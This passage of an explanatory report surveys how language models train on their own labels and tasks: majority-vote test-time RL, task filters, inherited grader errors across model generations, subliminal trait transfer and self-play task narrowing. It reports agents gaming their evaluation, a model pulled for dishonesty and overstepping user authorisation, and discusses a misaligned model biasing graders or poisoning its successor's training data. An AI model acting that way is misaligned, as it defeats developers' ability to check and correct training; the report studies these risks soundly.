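In round 1 of the example, B is 1 and V is 0.35, which gives 0.65. Sampling more answers shrinks V but can't change B. Their training method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, which could soften the update in round 1 but not in later rounds, where the wrong answer wins easily. They accept this limit because a model generally can't detect a confident wrong majority without outside information.

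### Why scores can rise anyway

Voting also strengthens right answers, so the average score can rise while some errors become permanent. Suppose a model practises on 100 questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. On the other 30 it gives the same wrong answer 70 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 58 percent. If training continues until the model always gives its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 percent, but it never answers any of those 30 questions correctly.

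Test-time reinforcement learning works much like this. It trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers, and uses a majority vote as the label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) tried this method on five small models and three sets of mathematics problems, and the method raised the score in all 15 combinations. The table shows the results for a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. AIME is the hardest set and MATH-500 the easiest.

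| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Vote among 16 answers, no training | 19.2% | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| One answer, after training on votes | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| One answer, after training on code-checked votes | 20.8% | 50.9% | 74.6% |

On AIME and AMC, training on votes brought the model close to the score it could already reach by voting, as one would expect if training mainly taught it to give its most common answer every time. On MATH-500 the trained model scored 8 points higher than voting had, so it must have learned something more there.

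Liao and colleagues also split MATH-500 by difficulty. Before training, the model got 25.9 percent of the easiest problems and 22.3 percent of the hardest right on a single attempt. After training on votes, it got 95.0 and 47.0 percent right. The starting accuracies were so close that they can't explain why voting worked much better on the easy problems. A right answer that appears in a quarter of attempts can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered, as they probably were on the easy problems. Some of the early failures may also have been only formatting errors.

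### How common false majorities are

Liao and colleagues compared the winning answers with the known correct answers and found that the share of questions with a wrong majority "rises sharply with difficulty". To correct these votes, they have a second model translate each solution into a Python program and run it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, usually five. Suppose nine of 15 solutions to the dates question answer 4 and six answer 5. If the checker confirms two of the 5s, those two count as ten votes, and 5 wins by 14 to 9.

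The check changed the winning answer on 5.4 percent of AIME questions, 10.75 percent of AMC questions and 12.87 percent of MATH-500 questions. These figures fall as the questions get harder, while false majorities become more common. On the hardest questions there may be few correct answers for the check to promote. A changed label isn't always correct, because the checking model's verdicts were right only about 73 percent of the time for the Qwen mathematics model.

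The checking model can also misread the dates question in the same way and confirm the 4s. When Liao and colleagues used a checking model with only 0.5 billion parameters, it often skipped the calculation and wrote a program that printed the answer it was meant to check. Training with this checker gave an average score of 14.3 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for plain voting.

In one experiment, training on votes made a model worse at a logic puzzle about two characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. The model solved 52.1 percent of new puzzles before training and 48.6 percent afterwards. When a logic solver checked the answers during training instead, it solved 78.5 percent. Two characters allow only four possible answers, so wrong answers are far more likely to match than in a problem whose answer can be any number.

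Other measurements fit this pattern. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on votes raised a Llama model's average score from 17.3 to 24.1 percent, but the model solved no 2025 AIME problems before or after training. Because the average score hides losses, the paper also tracks the ratio of problems whose labels become more accurate during training to those whose labels become less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a bigger gain, from 31.7 to 63.9 percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. It also finds, on 933 past AIME problems, that an answer's frequency is an imperfect guide to whether it is right.

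### Longer runs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero, the self-play method that takes its labels from votes, for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. Four common warning signs, including reward variance and the variety of generated text, fluctuated without signalling the decline.

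A fifth measure did give a warning. The researchers fitted a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. By round 3 the new text was no harder to predict than the old, and they attribute the later decline to this lack of new material. Wrong labels may have contributed, since R-Zero's labels became less accurate in the earlier tests. The 15-round run doesn't separate the two causes.

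Self-training can even rise and fall without any wrong majority. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from noisy real data, and each later model learns from the predictions of the one before. Because there are more inputs than examples, every refit loses part of what the previous model contained. At first the loss is mostly noise, which helps. Later refits mainly lose the signal. The error from lost signal after t refits is

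r²s × (1 − (s ÷ (s + τ))^(t+1))²,

where r² is the size of the signal, s is how strongly it shows in the inputs, and τ is the number of inputs per example minus one.

With the illustrative values r² = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the error from lost signal grows from 0.04 to 0.79 over four refits, while the error from noise falls from 1.04 to 0.12. The total error is lowest after two refits, at 0.62, and rises to 0.91 after four. A score that rises and then falls is therefore not enough to prove that wrong labels were the cause. This example can't explain why R-Zero declined, because language models are very different from linear regression.

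### Filtering the tasks

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) for the "pervasive instability" of set-ups in which a model rewards itself. Most attempts to fix the instability adjust the reward. Pu and colleagues tested whether which tasks enter training matters more than the reward.

They used Absolute Zero's task of predicting a program's output, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and solver. The experiment varied three things:

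- **The solver's reward.** In the grounded version, the solver earns 1 for matching the output that Python returns. In the self-consistency version, it earns the share of its 16 answers that agree with the one being scored.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts. In the grounded version, Python's output decides which attempts are right. In the ungrounded version, the output that the proposer itself claimed decides.
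- **The filter.** It runs each program twice and admits the task only if both runs work and give the same output. Without the filter, every proposal that software can parse enters training.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a control language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression returns a single whole number. The table gives each model's accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 14 percent on Python and 53 percent on the control language.

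| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

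On Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed. The models that collapsed also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, which the runs weren't training.

The solvers trained on self-consistency learned to agree on wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to its maximum and their accuracy was close to zero. Without the filter, many tasks have no definite answer, so the solver's easiest way to earn reward is to give the same answer every time. Pu and colleagues found that solvers end up earning more reward on such tasks than on sound ones.

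The solvers with grounded rewards failed for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stores a set. The output Python returned was then only one of several possible outputs, so a solver that understood the program perfectly could still predict a different one.

In the control language, which rules out such programs, only the solvers trained on self-consistency collapsed. The grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter. The test had 150 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The falls to 38 and 18 percent are therefore clear, but the 7 to 10 point gains with the filter are less certain.

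### A grounded proposer and a small leak

On Python without the filter, the self-consistency solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues explain that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The comparison also uses only one pair of training curves, and on the control language the model with the grounded proposer ended up 20 points better. The result suggests that better tasks don't protect a solver whose reward doesn't depend on correctness, but it is weak evidence that they make the collapse worse.

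Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failed tasks through the filter, with both rewards ungrounded. At 5 percent, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on new Python tasks hardly changed (66.8 percent, compared with 67.4). That accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent of the failed tasks got through, but only 0.4 percent when 40 percent did. At that point, the solver's average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer tracking only that average would have missed the collapse.

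In another run, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps, then let 5 percent of the failed tasks through. By step 500 accuracy was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent with a strict filter throughout. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start. Either the timing matters or runs vary a lot, and we can't tell which without repeated runs.

### Why the filter worked, and where it might not

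The filter ensures that each question has exactly one answer, but it doesn't give the solver that answer. This was enough for a solver trained on self-consistency to reach 67 percent, within 4 points of one trained on Python's outputs. Self-consistency probably worked because there are many ways to mispredict a program's output but only one correct prediction, so predictions that agree tend to be correct, as was the case on the easy mathematics problems.

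Both conditions are specific to the task. Running a program twice shows whether the question has one answer only because the question is about the program. If the proposer writes the dates task in English and misreads it, the proposer's program still gives the same output both times, so the task passes the filter. For a request for legal advice, the filter has no program to run. A developer could ask several models whether the question is clear, but that is another vote among models, and models acting as judges can be fooled in their own ways.

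Wrong answers also need to differ from one another. Pu and colleagues didn't test questions that the solver usually gets wrong in the same way. On such questions, the solver's answers would agree on the error even if every task had passed the filter.

### Labels built from easier answers

A model can also label a hard problem by splitting it into easier ones and joining the answers. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, study when this keeps working over several rounds. They show that

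share of wrong labels ≤ share with a wrong part + share where the joining rule fails.

The labels improve on the model's own direct answers whenever the right-hand side is smaller than the model's error rate on the whole problem.

The first term explains why models that started out stronger did much better. In one task, the model finds a route through a chain of rooms, and each label joins the model's routes through shorter stretches. A model that began by solving 99.4 percent of single rooms ended up solving 80.9 percent of chains of two to 13 rooms. A model that began at 79.9 percent reached only 19.4 percent. If a label joined 13 single-room answers with independent errors, it would be right about 92 percent of the time for the stronger model and 5 percent for the weaker one.

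An error in the rule for joining partial answers does the same kind of damage as a shared misreading. To add long numbers, Shin and colleagues had the model add them in blocks and write the block sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the label is 33105 instead of 3405. Without a filter, the model improved at first and then got worse. When the researchers removed sums with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving and learned to solve the kind of sum they had removed. They could write that filter because they knew where the rule fails, but nobody knows in advance what a model will misread.

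MuSiQue is a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer. In the first round, 45 percent of the labels were right for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, and 65 percent for one with 9 billion. The smaller model improved even though about half of its labels were wrong, but it improved less than the larger one. When the models labelled the same questions by answering them directly, they made little progress.

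Wrong labels did even less harm when an accurate check followed. Shin and colleagues had a small model apply five operations in a row to a piece of text. RL alone failed because the model never produced a correct answer to reward. When they first trained it briefly on joined labels, 77 percent of which were correct, and then switched to RL that scored the outcome, the model improved steadily.

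## When a model builds the training of its successor

A training run's feedback loop ends with the run, but developers can keep the tasks and graders and train later models on them. If model N writes the tasks, and model N+1 trains on them and then writes the next set, a misreading by model N can persist long after the developer has retired that model.

### How an error outlasts its author

Suppose each model in a series writes the day-counting tasks for the next one and sets the expected outputs by a vote among its own answers. RL then multiplies the odds of the accepted reading by 81, which is the same as tripling them four times. Each model starts from better pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text), so it misreads the task less often than its predecessor did at the same point. The numbers are invented.

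| Model | Misreads the task before RL | Source of the checks | Misreads the task after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Its own vote (wrong) | 99% |
| 2 | 30% | Model 1 (wrong) | 97% |
| 3 | 10% | Model 2 (wrong) | 90% |
| 4 | 3% | Model 3 (wrong) | 71% |
| 5 | 1% | Model 4 (wrong) | 45% |

Model 2 misread the task in only 30 percent of attempts before RL, so it would have learned the right answer if it had trained on its own most common answer. Instead, it trained on model 1's checks, and the error persisted until model 5, whose most common answer was right. Model 6 therefore got correct checks. A model can end the chain this way only if it misreads the task in fewer than about 1.2 percent of attempts before RL.

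A developer would see little wrong in the training records, because model 3's solve rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, as it would if the model were mastering a hard task. A better new model starts with a lower solve rate on a wrongly graded task, which makes the task look harder. A minimum solve rate of 2 to 3 percent would not exclude the task until model 5, and then only because it looked too difficult.

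Real training sets also contain correctly graded tasks on related questions, which would weaken the error, so the example probably exaggerates how long the error lasts. But models do inherit answers from older ones. The Code-A1 researchers used GPT-4o's solutions from the 2025 KodCode dataset to determine which tests were right when they trained their models the following year.

### What removes an inherited error

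Better pretraining data lowers a new model's starting error rate but leaves the stored checks unchanged. In the example, the starting rate falls from 60 to 3 percent and the error still gets through. The developer could discard the old tasks and have model 2 write its own, which would end this error at once. But model 2 would introduce its own mistakes, and the developer would lose the good tasks in the old set.

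Someone who reads the task and its expected output can correct the error directly. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI recommends cleaning RL datasets with AI agents, manual review and quality checks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Manual review matters here because an agent that misreads the dates task will approve the faulty check.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, the company estimated that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, so the figure doesn't measure how well Claude catches errors in its own code.

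Tests from outside the loop can also expose a problem. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

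When Anthropic applied the best method to its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. The method also scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on code. Anthropic noted that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. This fault differs from a shared misreading, but the original score hid it in the same way. Tests like these show that something is wrong, but not which of several hundred thousand tasks caused it.

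Developers may also have less time to look for mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a developer trains new models more often, a faulty grader can affect more of them before anyone finds it.

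### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how much work their models do, but most of it is about code and research in general, and only a small part is about the environments and graders used to train the next model.

Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent covers all the code it merges into its main codebase. That code could include graders, but Anthropic doesn't count them separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) adds an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude "leads", but this index also covers many kinds of work.

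*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the work of OpenAI's agents into six phases, using a scheme by Epoch AI. Training tasks would presumably fall under "Build", which covers "code and datasets". OpenAI reports growth in every phase but gives no separate figure for training environments or graders. It says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

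The clearest statement about graders came from OpenAI's disclosure of a mistake. During the training of several recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored transcripts for RL could sometimes also see the chain-of-thought reasoning of the models being trained. Developers usually avoid this because it could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, making that reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no sign of such damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its review. The episode confirms that OpenAI uses model graders in RL, and that a grading error can affect more than one model before the company discloses it.

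| Statement | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Code in general | Anthropic, about itself |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Research in general | Anthropic, about itself, with ratings by its own models |
| Agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August 2026 | Research in general | OpenAI, about itself |
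| Over half of agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks needed human intervention | Research in general | OpenAI, about itself, using an AI classifier |
| Model graders scored transcripts in RL | Graders | OpenAI, reviewed by Redwood Research |
| Z.ai and Moonshot automate environment generation and reward scoring | Environments and graders | MindStudio, a software vendor, on its blog |

MindStudio's claim is second-hand, although DeepSeek's published account of its own environment pipeline makes it plausible.

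Some of the self-reported figures also rely on models judging their own work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but a Claude judge decided what counted as success. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had a Claude judge compare the researcher's next step with a model's. The judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's step 64 percent of the time. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The judge therefore doesn't favour Claude regardless of quality, though it could still miss mistakes that it shares with the model.

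Claude has also begun to design training methods. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German trade article, describes an Anthropic system that searches the literature, proposes a way to train out a kind of misbehaviour, tries it and keeps what works. Anthropic reported improvements in all ten categories it tested, each measured on its own benchmark. A method the system selects for its benchmark score may work less well elsewhere, as happened with the nine agents' method.

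Outsiders can verify little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Those evaluators could find out how many of the company's graders Claude writes.

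### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The errors described so far are visible in the tasks. Anyone who counts the days can see that the expected output should be 5. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

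In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The students still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for control models trained on numbers from other teachers.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When they came from different base models, the trait generally didn't transfer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, but they began from the same initial weights.

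A short calculation shows why this matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training data respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. One small step of training the student to copy those outputs, using squared error, changes its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

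Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the data are only numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to each weight, and the calculation no longer holds.

The effect is also fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it largely to a small number of words or word fragments where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Leaving these out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

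These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. In RL, the policy writes its own attempts and a grader returns only a score, so much less of the older model's output reaches the new one. Cloud and colleagues didn't test whether a trait can pass through scores alone. But many developers combine RL with supervised training on examples written by models, and the results apply more directly to the supervised part.

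Successive models may well share a starting point. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI hoped to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model. Subliminal learning would also require training on GPT-6.1 Astra's outputs, which the report doesn't mention.

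Changing the base model and reading the data carefully therefore address separate problems. A new base model should block most subliminal transfer, but it will still learn from a faulty date check. A reviewer can find the faulty check but can't detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

### Shaping a successor on purpose

A model with aims that its developers don't want could try to pass them on to its successor. It might write graders that slightly favour attempts reflecting those aims, or leave out tests that would expose them. Anthropic describes a related possibility in *When AI builds itself*, where today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

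Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists poisoning future models' training data as one of several ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm, and judges the overall risk from that model to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a separate Anthropic risk report from February 2026, questioned that report's reliance on a staff survey and objected that its argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This criticism concerns how soon models might do most of the research, and thus how soon they might have many opportunities to influence their successors.

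To shape a successor deliberately, a model would need a lasting aim, some idea that its work will train another model, and the skill to bias that work without a reviewer noticing. An accidental shared error requires none of these. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and wrote tests that matched its misreading, and OpenAI accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to graders. Neither *When AI builds itself* nor *Research acceleration* reports a case of a model deliberately altering its successor's training.

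There is much more evidence of the accidental kind, but the lack of known deliberate cases is less reassuring than it seems, because a grader that a model had biased on purpose could look exactly like one with an accidental error. The agents in Anthropic's experiment also repeatedly tried to game their evaluation, although they were trying to improve their own scores and had no apparent interest in later models.

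Both kinds of faulty grader do the same damage, and a developer can find either by checking graders against an independent source. To learn which kind it was, investigators would need a record of how the model wrote the grader. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can later alter them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It describes a long-term aim of making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

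## How self-written tasks become narrower

A training loop can stop improving the model even when its answer to every task is correct, because the tasks have become too similar. This can happen in three ways. The proposer may keep writing the kinds of task it produces most easily. A filter may discard every task that a reference solver fails, which also removes the harder kinds of task. And a proposer rewarded for a particular solve rate may find one easy way to reach it and keep using it.

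### Tasks that are easy to write

Model-written tasks cluster on a few topics even before RL. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) sorted a small Qwen model's output by topic before training the model to write tasks. The most common topic made up about 30 percent of its coding puzzles and 60 percent of its mathematics problems. The one-line bugs in Self-play SWE-RL came from the same tendency.

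In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, such as a flight-booking function, on tasks that another copy of the model wrote. They expected a general request for varied tasks to produce the same few patterns, so they specified a subject area, a type of interaction, the number of tools on offer and the number of calls in the answer in each prompt. They describe the method as using zero data, but people choose the options and how often each one comes up, so part of the variety comes from people.

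*GASP*, which steers self-play towards hard coding questions, rejects a new question if its text and code are nearly identical to those of an accepted question. Without this check, the questions in some runs came to follow only a few patterns. The average benchmark score fell by less than a point, but the spread across three runs grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points. The check only catches near-copies, so many sorting puzzles with different wording might all pass.

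### What a filter throws out

Many pipelines keep a task only if some solver can solve it, because an unsolved task may be broken. Suppose a proposer writes two types of task equally often, none of them broken, and the reference solver succeeds on 80 percent of attempts at one type and 5 percent at the other. The table shows what different filters keep.

| Rule for keeping a task | Easy type kept | Hard type kept | Resulting mix |
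|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which must succeed | 80% | 5% | 94 to 6 |
| Eight attempts, at least one of which succeeds | Almost 100% | 34% | About 75 to 25 |
| Four attempts, all of which succeed | 41% | 0.0006% | Almost 100 to 0 |

To keep 90 percent of the hard tasks, the filter would need about 45 attempts at each one. Real pipelines often require answers to agree instead. Wolf and colleagues counted a mathematics problem only if two models, answering twice each, gave the same answer all four times. The vote in *rStar-Coder* also requires agreement, and far more problems passed it for some contests than for others.

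The effect compounds if the proposer learns from the tasks that survive. If each round's proposals follow the mix that passed the previous filter, and the solve rates stay the same, the eight-attempt filter gives a 90 to 10 mix after two rounds and 96 to 4 after three. In practice, the solver also trains on the hard tasks that pass the filter, which should raise its solve rate on them and slow the narrowing.

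### Difficult theorems that teach nothing

Wei and colleagues described how a proposer could, in theory, exploit a reward based on the solve rate. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a Stanford paper from April 2026, shows this happening in a long training run.

The researchers took 3,323 theorems, mostly machine translations of school, competition and undergraduate problems into the language of Lean, a proof checker for mathematics. The aim was to prove as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs, acted as Solver, Conjecturer and Guide. Each round worked as follows:

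1. The Solver made eight attempts at every theorem.
2. For each theorem that the Solver had never proved, the Conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one, and the Solver made eight attempts at that too.
3. Lean checked the proofs. The Solver trained on the correct ones, except those for theorems it could already prove more than half the time.
4. The Guide scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the Conjecturer trained on that score combined with the solve rate s.

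Before scaling, the Conjecturer's reward for a theorem was

(1 − s) × (relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion ranges from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. The first factor becomes 0 if all eight attempts failed or if the solve rate was among the top 30 percent in the batch. The second factor becomes 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem that the Solver proves once in eight attempts, with a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises, scores 0.875 × 7, or about 6.1. The same theorem would score 0 if its conclusion were a string of unrelated alternatives.

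Without the Guide's score, both versions of that theorem would have earned 0.875. When the researchers removed the score, the Conjecturer drifted towards the second kind. More than 80 percent of its theorems ended up with disjunctive conclusions ("A or B or C"), compared with under 10 percent of the original theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length.

Such theorems can be hard without being instructive. An invented example is the statement that for every whole number n, either n is a multiple of 7, or n² + n is even, or n + 3 is less than n. It is true because n² + n is always even. The Solver has to work out which alternative to prove, and the Conjecturer can make that search longer by adding more alternatives, without adding any mathematics worth learning.

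Lean checked every proof, so the Solver was never rewarded for an incorrect one. But a sound proof checker only establishes that a proof is correct, so it also accepts correct proofs of pointless theorems. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer supplied more theorems suitable for training, but the Solver proved fewer of the original theorems. The drift began after about 4 million attempts, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

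### How much the Guide helped

To compare methods, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once and estimated where that share would level off. The estimate for full self-play, which ran for 200 rounds, was 7 percent higher than for the best version of plain RL on the same theorems. Full self-play also proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that plain RL never proved. This second figure somewhat overstates self-play's advantage, because it comes from a run with about twice as many attempts, and another run of plain RL would probably have proved a few of those theorems too.

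The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. But the small model had practised on those theorems for the whole run, so it isn't necessarily the better prover in general.

The Guide accounts for only a small part of the gain. The fitted ceiling was 67.1 percent with it and 65.5 percent without. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points, and they advise caution about smaller differences. The refits don't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved theorem mattered more. A Conjecturer that saw no target and had no Guide did no better than plain RL.

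The researchers also shaped the Guide's judgement. They ran a long trial, read the resulting theorems, and told the Guide to mark down the faults they found. The Conjecturer could still earn full marks for theorems with faults nobody had noticed. The researchers kept the Guide fixed throughout, and expect that it would also have to learn for harder problems.

The Solver can also become too narrow. When the researchers trained it with a group-relative rule similar to GRPO, it soon gave nearly the same proof every time. Most theorems then had a solve rate of 0 or 1. The Conjecturer gets no reward for such theorems, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than RL alone.

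### Aiming at real problems

GASP also gives the proposer a target, which is a real coding question. The researchers started with 601 contest questions and kept the 146 that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in all 100 attempts, both before and throughout several training runs. The proposer receives one of these and writes an easier variant, which is kept if the solver succeeds 30 to 70 percent of the time. The proposer then receives only the easier variant and writes a harder version of it, with a target success rate of 10 to 50 percent. As in Absolute Zero, the answers come from running the proposer's program.

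| Training | Questions solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| RL on the 601 real questions | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and real questions together | 19.9% | 34.5% |

GASP's real targets raised its score 2.5 points above Absolute Zero's at 20 attempts. The comparison isn't quite even, because GASP chose the best checkpoint of each run using the test questions and had only one published Absolute Zero model to compare with. Absolute Zero solved none of the 146 target questions, while GASP solved 11 at some point in its three runs, though it often could no longer solve them by the next checkpoint.

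One published example shows the limits of the stepping stones. The target asks how far a person in iron armour can move on a grid where magnets hold him in place. The easier variant asks for the largest open area in a maze, which is the same idea without the magnets. The harder variant allows diagonal connections and adds "additional complex patterns of walls", a vague requirement. The researchers found that models often make tasks harder by piling on constraints, and that nothing in the method checks whether a stepping stone leads towards the target.

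*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the solve rate with an estimate of what training on a task would do. For any solution, one can calculate a gradient, which determines how a training step would change each of the model's weights. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the average gradient for a set of reference problems that the developer cares about. A small training step of size η on the proposed task then reduces the error on the reference problems by about η × (g · g_ref). The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two,

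reward = (g · g_ref) ÷ (|g| × |g_ref|).

Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients stops the proposer from getting a higher reward just by writing tasks with large gradients. In a toy model with two weights, let g_ref be (1, 1). A task with gradient (2, 2) points in the same direction as g_ref and gets a reward of 1. A task with gradient (6, 0) has a larger dot product with g_ref, 6 instead of 4, but gets a reward of only 0.71.

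The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's set-up, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference and keeping them out of the proposer's prompts. Averaged over three runs, the new reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is well outside the variation between runs, but the mathematics gain is less certain. The new reward also uses about a third more computing. With equal computing, it led by about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

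In a second test, on the same 3,323 Lean theorems, the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the proposer had just been shown. The proposer learned to return near-copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. They made up 96 percent of its eligible proposals by round 75. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, 1 minus the share of words in common with the original, kept near-copies below 0.5 percent from round 60 onwards. This version needed 40 percent fewer GPU-hours to match what a solve-rate reward achieved in 150 rounds. By round 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the solve-rate reward, so nearly all the benefit was in speed. Each method had only one run.

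### Predicting difficulty without running the solver

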